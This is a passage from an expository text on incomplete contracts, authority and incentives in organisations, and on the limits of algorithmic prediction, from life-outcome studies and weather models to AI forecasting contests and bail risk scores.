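In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Maskin and Tirole found a weakness in this reasoning. The power plant avoids investing because it foresees how much the mine will take from it. It therefore knows a good deal about its future payoffs, even if it has never thought about ash. They asked why the two firms do not write those payoffs into the contract and fill in the physical details later.

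For example, a town wants a flood defence that nobody has invented yet. An engineering firm can spend 30 million trying to invent one, and both sides expect the result to be worth 50 million to the town. They sign a short contract under which the firm will describe its invention when it has one, and the town may then buy it for 45 million or decline. The town will buy because it gains 5 million, and the firm will invest because it gains 15 million. Neither has to know beforehand whether the invention will be a gate, a pump or something else.

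A fixed price fails if the value might turn out to be 35 million, because the town would then decline an invention it could use. The price has to follow the value, which a court cannot observe and the town has a reason to understate. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, explains how to make each side tell the truth. A simplified version, with invented figures in millions, works like this:

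1. The town announces what the invention is worth to it, and agrees to pay 5 less than that.
2. The firm may challenge the announcement. If it does, the town pays the firm a fine of 40, and the firm offers the town two deals. It must choose them so that a town which had told the truth would prefer the first.
3. If the town takes the second deal, it has shown that it lied, and that deal goes ahead. If it takes the first, the firm must pay 80 to an outsider for making a false challenge.

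Suppose the invention is worth 50 to the town, but the town announces 20, hoping to pay 15. The firm challenges this and lets the town either go without the invention or buy it for 22. A town that valued the invention at 20 would go without, but this town buys because it gains 28, and so reveals that it lied. It has paid 62 in total, when it would have paid 45 if it had told the truth. If the town had been truthful, the firm could not have designed an offer to catch it, and would have lost more than it gained by challenging. Both sides can work this out in advance, so the town tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

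In Maskin's full version, both sides invest and make announcements. The price equals the announced value plus the announced production cost plus a constant, which may be negative. Each side then receives the whole benefit of its own investment, so it invests whenever that benefit exceeds the cost of investing. The constant determines how the two sides split the total gain.

Maskin and Tirole proved that, under certain conditions, the parties to a contract can do as well as if they had described every state in advance. This general result is often called the irrelevance theorem. In the proof, the parties number the future actions and forecast the payoffs from each without knowing what the actions will be. The contract states which payoffs they want to reach. After the event, they say which real action each number stands for, and a system of challenges keeps them honest.

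One condition is that both sides eventually learn the true payoffs, and that a court can check whether a proposed action is possible. Another is that the facts the contract would have depended on still affect what someone wants. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose product comes out blue if he worked hard and red if he did not, while its quality depends partly on luck. If the parties could have foreseen the colours, they would have agreed to pay him for a blue product, and he would have borne no risk from bad luck. If they could not, his pay has to depend on quality. A system of challenges cannot reveal the colour afterwards, because nobody's choices depend on it. In such cases, being unable to describe the future does make people worse off. Maskin and Tirole point out that almost no existing model of incomplete contracts includes such a case.

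### Tearing the contract up

The short contract for the flood defence has a more obvious weakness, which is that renegotiation brings back the hold-up problem. Once the invention exists, the town can decline to buy it for 45 million and then propose a new deal. The firm has already spent its 30 million and has no other customer, so if the two bargain equally, it accepts 25 million. The firm foresees this and never starts work.

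Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could ban renegotiation by registering the contract publicly and adding a penalty clause. The clause would cancel any second contract and let whichever party reported it collect a large penalty from the other, so neither would dare to sign one. Tirole's survey presents the disagreement as a conversation between two theorists. One doubts that a court would stop two willing parties from making a trade that benefits both. The other answers that courts also send people to prison, even though the crime has already happened and prison only adds to the harm.

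Renegotiation also weakens the system of challenges. When a challenge fails, the firm owes 80 million to an outsider, and the firm and the town would both rather split that money. If the town expects to receive 40 million from the split, a town that has lied will turn down the invention, because buying it would gain the town only 28 million, and a justified challenge would fail. Paying the whole fine to the town would give it even more reason to turn down the invention.

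Maskin's solution is to replace the fine with a coin-toss bet between the firm and the town. Suppose the firm has 500 million and its utility is the square root of its wealth. If it has to toss a coin for 400 million, it ends up with 900 or 100 million, and its average utility is (30 + 10)/2 = 20. It would have the same utility with a certain 400 million, so the toss is as bad for the firm as a fine of 100 million. But the town gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. The two sides might agree to cancel the toss after a false challenge, but the firm would have to pay the town heavily for its consent. In the theorem, the stakes can be as large as necessary, but real firms and towns could not afford such stakes.

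Defenders of incomplete contracts answered with models in which renegotiation does more damage. In 1999 Ilya Segal studied a buyer and a seller who know they will want to trade one of *n* possible goods but do not yet know which. Some of the other goods would be worthless to the buyer, and some extremely expensive to make. If the contract lets the seller choose, he can threaten to deliver a worthless good, and if it lets the buyer choose, she can threaten to demand an expensive one, so they end up bargaining either way. Segal proved that as *n* grows, even the best contract becomes hardly better than no contract. Hart and Moore reached a similar conclusion in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999).

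These results show that property rights can matter even when people are fully rational, but they do not depend on unforeseen events. In Segal's model, the buyer and seller can describe all *n* goods from the start. Both models assume that people are indifferent to risk. Maskin argues that the results depend on this assumption, because the threat of a random outcome does not deter someone who cares only about the average payoff.

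Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening reported a more practical problem with the challenges in 2021. In their experiments, people retaliated against justified challenges, even at a cost to themselves, because they resented the large fines. Others then became reluctant to challenge lies. The economists designed a version that takes this resentment into account, and people were much more honest under it. Large fines are therefore a poor choice, but the experiments do not rule out the general method.

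### Contracts and resentment

Hart and Moore took up resentment themselves in 2008, proposing that a contract acts as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. People who receive less than that feel cheated and respond by doing the minimum the contract requires. Suppose a contract allows any price from 40 to 80, and the buyer pays 50. A seller who felt entitled to 80 has a grievance of 30. If he cuts corners in ways that cost the buyer half that amount, she loses 15. A fixed price of 50 would have given him nothing to resent, but if his costs rose to 60 he would refuse to trade.

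The theory therefore gives a reason for rigid contracts unrelated to the cost of writing them. Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested it by having sellers compete for contracts with either a fixed price or a range of prices. Sellers could later pay a small amount to lower the quality, and they did this much more often when the contract had left the price open. In another experiment, they found that a contract no longer acted as a reference point when competition had not set its terms. A town with only one possible builder may therefore get less goodwill from a fixed price than a town that held an auction.

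The participants knew from the start that costs would be either high or low. The experiments are good evidence that leaving a decision open can cause resentment, but they did not test how people react to an event that nobody had imagined.

### Whether anyone can forecast the payoffs

The dispute over the irrelevance theorem is about whether people can forecast the value of an event they cannot describe. Maskin concedes that this "may well be too much to expect". Tirole suspects that people faced with something unfamiliar compare it with situations they remember. Two parties will usually remember different situations and so make different forecasts, but the theorem assumes that they share one forecast.

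A research agency that has paid for 200 inventions can base a shared forecast on what they turned out to be worth, but a town that commissions a single flood defence has no such record. Under Maskin's method, the town still needs a forecast to decide whether to sign, the firm needs one to decide how much to spend, and both need one to set the constant in the price. The announcements don't require a forecast, because they come after the invention exists.

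The method also needs a date by which both sides know the payoffs. If the town discovers ten years after buying the new defence that it traps groundwater, the announcements and challenges are long over, and somebody has to decide whether to pull it down. An owner can make that decision even if nobody had considered groundwater before.

Choosing the right owner is harder, because the argument for letting the plant buy the mine used forecasts of 50, 40 and 16 million. Hart's theory and its critics both assume that payoffs can be forecast, and this assumption fails under radical uncertainty. The models of unawareness described earlier avoid it, but economists have not agreed on how to apply them to contracts. A rough comparison may sometimes be enough. If the plant's investment is clearly much more important than the manager's, the plant should own the mine even if every figure is wrong by half.

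### Having the right to decide and getting one's way

A council can hold the right to decide and still do whatever its engineer recommends. In 1997 Aghion and Tirole called the right to decide *formal authority* and the power to get one's way *real authority*. They argued that real authority goes to whoever has the information.

In an example based on the version in Tirole's survey, a council asks its engineer to find a project for some flooded streets. The council and the engineer each have a favourite among the possible projects but must investigate to find out which it is. The council's favourite is worth 100 to the council, and the engineer's is worth 10 to him, perhaps in professional pride. There is a 0.6 chance that both favourites are the same project. If they differ, each side gets 0 from the other's favourite. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both, and choosing a project at random would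 be disastrous. The engineer can always find his favourite by investigating, but the effort reduces his payoff by 6.

If the council has found its own favourite, it overrules the engineer, and his work was pointless. Otherwise it follows his advice, because his project is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 to it on average, and he has real authority. When the council finds its favourite half the time, investigating gains him only 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, so he does not investigate.

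| Arrangement | Engineer's gain from investigating | Does he investigate? | Average value to the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council decides and is informed half the time | 5 | No | 50 |
| Engineer decides | 7 | Yes | 60 |
| Council decides and is informed 30 per cent of the time | 7 | Yes | 72 |

In the second row, the council still learns its favourite project half the time, but it can only suggest it to the engineer. The council gains by handing over the decision, even though the engineer will sometimes choose a project that is useless to it. It does better still by keeping the decision and learning less, but a council with time to spare will be tempted to check. Aghion and Tirole suggested that an organisation can remove this temptation by giving a manager too many subordinates to supervise closely.

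Tirole also describes ways to divide the decision. If the council and the engineer must both agree, either can block a project, so the streets are more likely to stay flooded. The council could instead let the engineer choose any project but require him to choose one. These rules suit a problem that has not yet appeared because nobody has to describe the projects in advance, but someone must still judge how often the engineer's aims will match the council's.

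### Paying for what can be measured

The council could pay the engineer for results instead of deciding who is in charge. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why this can do harm when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose the engineer is willing to work ten hours a day for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides them. The council can count the metres of wall he repairs, but it cannot tell how carefully he looks for new dangers. The daily value of his work, in hundreds, is the hours he spends on repairs multiplied by the hours he spends looking. The council asks him to spend five hours on each, and on a fixed wage he does, so the value is 25. If the council adds a bonus for every metre repaired, he spends all ten hours on repairs, and the value falls to zero. A larger bonus might persuade him to spend twelve hours on repairs, but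 the value would still be zero.

The council must reward an extra hour on each task equally if it wants the engineer to keep working on both. It cannot pay a bonus for hours it cannot observe, so it should not pay one for hours on the other task either. Holmström and Milgrom used this to explain why so many employees receive fixed wages even when their employers can measure part of their work well. An algorithm whose objective function covers only measurable results presents a similar problem. The argument for a fixed wage depends on the engineer being willing to do some work without a bonus. If he would do nothing on a fixed wage, a bonus would at least get the wall repaired.

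Holmström and Milgrom also connected pay with ownership. A contractor who owns his van and tools has a reason to look after them, so a customer can safely pay him by the job. An employee paid by the job may wear out the firm's van. Holmström and Milgrom therefore expected contract work to combine strong bonuses, ownership of the tools and freedom from orders, and employment to combine fixed wages, the employer's tools and close direction.

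Trials with schoolteachers have produced mixed evidence. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied Kenyan schools in which teachers could win prizes for exam results. The teachers held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exam, but were absent as often as before and set no more homework. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on others. In Andhra Pradesh, India, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman tested bonuses based on mathematics and language scores, and the pupils also did better in science and social studies. Better reading and arithmetic probably helped them in those subjects, but spending more hours repairing a wall does not make it easier for an engineer to look for groundwater.

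## How much of the future algorithms can predict

The better a council can predict what will happen, the less it has to leave to its engineer's judgement. Algorithms already predict some things well, such as tomorrow's weather, and others badly, such as a teenager's school grades. Some researchers think the failures show a lasting limit on prediction, while others blame missing data and weak models.

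### Sources of error

Some prediction errors arise because a model's designers chose an unsuitable method or trained it on too few cases, and they can often correct both. But even a model that has learned everything it can from its records will make errors, which have four main sources. Suppose a school uses old records to predict its pupils' grades.

| Source of error | Example | What would reduce it |
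|---|---|---|
| Noise | A pupil guesses an answer and happens to be right | Nothing |
| Unmeasured causes | A neighbour gets a pupil to school every day, and no record mentions her | Recording the cause |
| Distribution shift | The school starts marking more strictly | Records made since the change |
| Unlisted events | Something nobody had considered closes the school, so there are no grades | Someone thinking of it beforehand |

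Engineers usually test a model on cases from the same place and period as its training data. Such a test measures errors from noise and unmeasured causes but misses most errors from distribution shift and unlisted events, so a model may do worse in use than in its test.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict outcomes for American children at age 15. The data came from a study that has followed thousands of families who had a child in a large city around 2000, many with unmarried parents. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams also received the age-15 outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the others.

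There were six outcomes: the child's average school grade, the child's perseverance or "grit", the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The organisers scored each set of predictions by

R² = 1 − (total squared error of the predictions) / (total squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

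Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that squared errors were 20 per cent smaller than those from predicting the average, so the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller.

The best entries were only slightly better than a simple four-variable benchmark model, and many were worse. The benchmark used the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

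Weak models probably don't explain the poor predictions. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and they mostly failed on the same families. Combining the predictions should have helped if each method had missed something different, but it brought no substantial improvement. But every team had the same variables, so the contest could not separate noise from unmeasured causes. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

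A low R² can also make a useful prediction look worthless when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, a paper on scoring yes-or-no predictions, reports that only 6 per cent of the training families had been evicted. Suppose a model correctly finds that half the families have a 10 per cent chance of eviction and the other half a 2 per cent chance. Its R² is 0.0016/0.0564, or about 0.03. Yet a charity with money to help half the families could use the model to reach five sixths of those who would otherwise lose their homes.

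### Why the grades were hard to predict

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. They first divided the expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = variance among people with identical records + average squared gap between the prediction and those people's average

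Suppose four children have identical records and later get average grades of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Their mean is 3.0, with a variance of 0.625. A model that predicts 2.8 for all of them has a mean squared error of 0.665, which is the variance plus 0.2². The best possible model using these records would predict 3.0 and still have an error of 0.625. Lundberg and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible, meaning that no method can reduce it with the same records. A new variable that separated the two weaker pupils from the two stronger ones would allow a model to reduce it to 0.0625.

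Adding more children to the data brings a model's predictions closer to the true average for each group of children with the same recorded characteristics, but it doesn't reduce the variance within those groups. Adding more variables reduces that variance but makes the averages harder to estimate. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have to estimate 500,500 weights from data on 2,121 children.

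The interviews revealed several kinds of information missing from the survey data. Bella's father died after the last survey used for the predictions, her mother became depressed, and Bella later dropped out of school. Charles got an average grade of 1.75 against a prediction of 3.15, while taking online classes in the basement and often playing video games. Lola did better than predicted, 3.75 against 3.04, and an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school during a difficult period. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers, but this did not show that they physically fought. Hennessey's average grade was 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71.

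A death that happens after a forecast is made at age nine has the same effect on the forecast as noise, because nobody could have recorded it in advance. A survey could have asked about neighbours, but Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. Their explanations are also easier to find after the event. Some children lose a parent and keep their grades up, but a researcher who knows that a child did badly may blame the bereavement. To limit this bias, the main interviewer in each case did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

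### More outcomes and more people

Outcomes beyond the contest's six were also hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

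Some outcomes were much more predictable. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These change slowly or follow a regular course, so earlier measurements predict them well. A model that used only the child's sex and height at age nine predicted height at 15 about as well as the best of the complex models. Across all the outcomes, the median gain in R² over a single-variable model was 0.01.

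The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only a parent and 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern among scientists, whose careers are harder to predict when they are junior. Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same generation, so a welfare agency that applied such a model to children born later would probably get worse results. Cantrell's team has not yet tested several newer methods, including models first trained on many other tables of data.

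In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested whether much larger datasets would improve predictions. They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the following three years. Some teams used government records on about four million people, covering their work, income, housing and relatives. Others used a survey whose training set had known outcomes for only 987 people.

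The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Data | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| A few facts such as age and partnership | Government records | 0.19 |
| Best model | Government records | 0.59 |
| Stated intention to have children | Survey | 0.64 |
| Best model | Survey | 0.76 |

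The best model using government records identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of those it predicted would have a child did. A language model and another neural network, which treated each life as a sequence of events, scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. Enlarging the training set beyond about 100,000 people improved the predictions very little.

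The scores for the two kinds of data are not directly comparable, because more of the people in the survey had children. But when Sivak and colleagues tested the best model of each kind on the same 395 people, the survey model was more accurate. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. That question improved the predictions more than millions of extra records did, so in this case unmeasured causes limited accuracy more than a shortage of cases did.

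Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much chance limits prediction. They simulated a population in which everyone's intentions were known and fixed, and only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure were random. The best possible score on the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births resulted from contraceptive failure. Better data might therefore raise the score well above 0.76, but not to 1. The real limit may be lower because people also separate, lose jobs and change their minds.

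Other records may hold information that questionnaires miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports successful predictions from essays by British children born in 1958. According to the paper, the result may not apply to today's pupils. The result also concerns education and mental ability, which are more stable than eviction or job loss.

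### Why weather forecasting works

Learned weather models have been far more successful. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of global weather data. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It makes a ten-day forecast by repeating this step 40 times, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Its 2024 successor, GenCast, produces a range of possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead. It beat the European Centre's equivalent on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. The Centre began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025.

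Weather suits algorithmic prediction because air follows the same physical laws every year, and weather stations and satellites measure it all over the world. Forecasters can also check their predictions against the actual weather every day. A forecast of rain does not change the chance of rain, whereas a forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail. Learned weather models still depend on physics. GraphCast, for example, trained on complete weather maps that scientists produced by combining scattered observations with a physical model.

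Weather forecasts lose their skill after about two weeks, meaning that they no longer beat a simple alternative such as the average for the time of year. This happens because small errors in the starting measurements grow. If an error doubles every day and a half, measuring the starting state ten times as accurately extends the forecast by about five days, since it takes 3.3 doublings to multiply an error by ten. But in 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that the limit cannot be pushed back indefinitely, because errors at smaller scales grow faster. If the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, the total gain stays below four days however many halvings follow.

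Some recent evidence casts doubt on the two-week figure. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting data until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed, and the forecasts then kept some skill for more than 30 days. Forecasters can't do this in advance because it requires knowing the later weather. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that a learned model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so such models may make the atmosphere seem more predictable than it is.

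Distribution shift also affects weather models. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data and tested it on the strongest ones. It forecast ordinary weather as well as before but could not forecast these storms accurately. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill. A model can therefore handle an event that is new to one region if its training data include similar events from another.

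### Forecasting world events

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting politics and business, even though neither follows fixed equations. These systems use language models to search the news, break a question into parts and estimate a probability. Researchers compare the systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests.

In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of the best AI systems with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. An AI team had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. But in the individual rankings, nine of the ten professionals finished above every AI system.

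Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) extrapolated from earlier results that AI would match the best human forecasters in about six months, and noted that some in the field expected this sooner. On 5 September, an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also mentions a developer who used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. This is weaker evidence than the contest because the return was the sixth-best in the market's history, and traders who lost money get less attention.

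The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reports on a continuing test with two kinds of question. Some are generated automatically from data series, such as share prices, while others come from prediction markets and more often concern single events. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and on market questions one made by Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

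Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It also pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that AI does best on questions about data series, and that in April superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and superforecasters had lost that lead by July, but the institute itself accepts that the old human baseline is a weakness.

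Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for each market question, so an entrant can do well by copying it. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters in the test had scored worse than the price. After allowing for the chance that a few of so many forecasters would beat the price by luck, Dominus found that none had reliably done so. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. So parity on these questions does not show that either knew more than the market.

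AI forecasters owe much of their success to the amount they can read. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes a program that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He thinks human judgement matters less than he once believed, because people often rely on it when a full analysis would take too long. He also says AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that others make.

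### What the questions leave out

Organisers can score a contest question only if it has a deadline and a list of possible answers. The question about OpenAI's shares has two answers, and somebody had to think of it before anyone could forecast it. An event that nobody thought to ask about does not affect any forecaster's score. Unlike the study of American families, these contests test forecasters against real changes in the world, but they provide little evidence about radical uncertainty.

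Organisations can also ask "what if" questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Newer systems may do better, and the institute is preparing another test.

Even an accurate answer to a "what if" question can mislead someone making a decision. Suppose high sea walls halve the chance of a flood, and councils build them only on exposed coasts.

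| Coast | Chance of a flood with a low wall | Chance of a flood with a high wall |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 60% | 30% |
| Sheltered | 10% | 5% |

A forecaster who does not know what kind of coast a town has should give a 30 per cent chance of a flood if the town builds a high wall and 10 per cent if it builds a low one. Both forecasts are correct, but a council that compared them would wrongly conclude that high walls cause floods. To choose a wall, the council needs to know how likely a flood would be with each wall on the same coast. A contest cannot score forecasts of that comparison directly, because each town builds only one wall.

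### Sunstein's argument about missing data

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI will remain unable to predict some outcomes. His examples in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024) include a coin toss, Barack Obama's election as seen from 2006, and Taylor Swift's worldwide fame as seen from 2005. He attributes these failures to a lack of adequate data, not to randomness. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that he is answering people who think AI could make a success of central economic planning, which Friedrich Hayek had attacked long before.

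Persi Diaconis and his colleagues built a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it always lands the same way up. The uncertainty in an ordinary toss therefore comes from not knowing exactly how the coin left the hand.

Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not* reports that Sunstein also counts revolutions and hit songs among the things that are difficult to predict. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model shows why revolutions are. Suppose 100 people are in a square. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last person, who will join once 99 are. All 100 end up protesting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first protests. A survey could describe 99 of the 100 people correctly and still predict a revolution that does not happen. People may also hide their views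 from the survey, or not know what they would do.

Some of the data needed to predict hit songs do not exist beforehand. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts offered 48 little-known songs to about 14,000 people online. They divided most of the participants into eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise the ranking varied greatly from group to group. Every group heard the same songs, so studying the songs more closely could not have revealed which would win in a particular group.

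Sunstein's examples show that nobody could have been certain of these outcomes, but a forecast can be useful without certainty. Someone who gave Obama a 10 per cent chance in 2006 could have been well calibrated, and a party or an investor could have used that figure. The recent contests do not refute Sunstein, since most of their questions concern the next few months, while his political examples look two to ten years ahead. His argument is strongest where small, unrecorded differences decide the result, and weaker where a rough probability is enough to act on.

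### What would settle the dispute

Researchers can plot a model's error against the amount of data it has learned from. Suppose the error is 0.30 after 1,000 cases, 0.25 after 10,000 and 0.225 after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in data lowers the error by half as much as the one before, so the error is approaching 0.20, and more cases of the same kind will not take it below that. If the third figure were 0.20 instead, the curve would show no sign of a limit yet.

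A flat curve shows a limit only for the measurements and methods used. The Dutch curve for government records had nearly flattened, yet asking people about their plans gave better predictions. To show a lasting limit, researchers would have to find that the error does not fall as they add new kinds of measurement and better models. Ideally, they would also have an independent estimate of the role of chance, like the one from reproductive biology. On present evidence, much of the error in predicting individual lives remains despite larger datasets and newer models, while forecasts of public events are still improving.

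Those curves cannot measure how well anyone anticipates an event that is not on the list of questions. A contest could measure this by having entrants write the questions themselves. In January, each person or AI system would submit 100 precise questions about the coming year. In December, judges who had not seen the questions would list the 50 events that mattered most, and the organisers would count how many of them each entrant had asked about. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that the most advanced models can already write their own questions and assign probabilities to the answers. However, he sells such a system, and it is harder to write questions about events that turn out to matter than to write questions in general. The judges might also disagree about which events mattered,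 since a town whose streets had flooded might choose different events from a bank.

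## Whether people decide better where the model does not fit

Since forecasts can miss events that nobody listed, a common proposal is to let an algorithm decide routine cases and a person decide unusual ones. This helps only if people notice the unusual cases and decide them better than the algorithm would. An algorithm's mistake on an unusual case doesn't show that a person would have got it right.

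### The professor with the broken leg

Researchers have compared experts with formulas for about a century. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men who came before the Illinois parole board one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) compares Burgess's results with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists.

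| Forecaster | Correct when expecting a man to keep parole | Correct when expecting him to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula had to make a prediction for every man.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected similar studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 46 per cent of them and experts in fewer than 6 per cent, with little difference in the rest. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, formulas were more accurate in 52 per cent and experts in 10 per cent.

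Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema on a Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg, so anyone who knows about it should predict that he will stay at home. The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to confirm and nearly always keeps people at home, but most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker.

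Suppose the formula predicts 1,000 times that such a professor will go to the cinema, and is right 900 times. In 20 cases the professor has a broken leg and stays at home. A colleague who overrides the formula only in those cases is right 920 times. If she also overrides it on 50 hunches, and the professor stays at home in only 5 of those cases, she gains 5 correct predictions and loses 45. Her total falls to 880, below the formula's 900, even though she was right about every broken leg. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that experts who are free to override a formula usually find too many exceptions.

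Recht argues that comparisons between experts and formulas favour the formula because researchers score them on averages. The average outcome among people with identical records is the best forecast anyone can make from those records alone. An expert can do better only by knowing something that the records omit. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes do, but wanted someone to count how often they were right when they overrode the formula. Recht adds that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, neither the expert nor the formula can predict them.

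### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions provide a larger and more recent test. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and in New York the law told them to consider mainly whether the defendant would return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on New York City's records from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that it could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed dates.

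Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this partly by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. That assumption fails if judges jailed people for good reasons that are not in the records. They therefore also used a comparison that does not need this assumption and relies instead on courts assigning cases to lenient and strict judges more or less at random.

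Suppose, using invented figures, that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 15 miss court. The program takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and picks the 10 it ranks as most likely to miss court. If 7 of those 10 did miss court, jailing all 10 would have left 80 people released and 11 missed court dates, 4 fewer than under the strict judge. The outcomes for all 90 are known because the lenient judge released them.

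Those judges worked without the program. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in another large city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. In 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, they overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

A judge might override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They used differences between judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of defendants with low risk scores, and 10 per cent of those released miss court or are arrested again. Another judge releases 90 per cent, and 12 per cent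 of those released do so. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 14 per cent.

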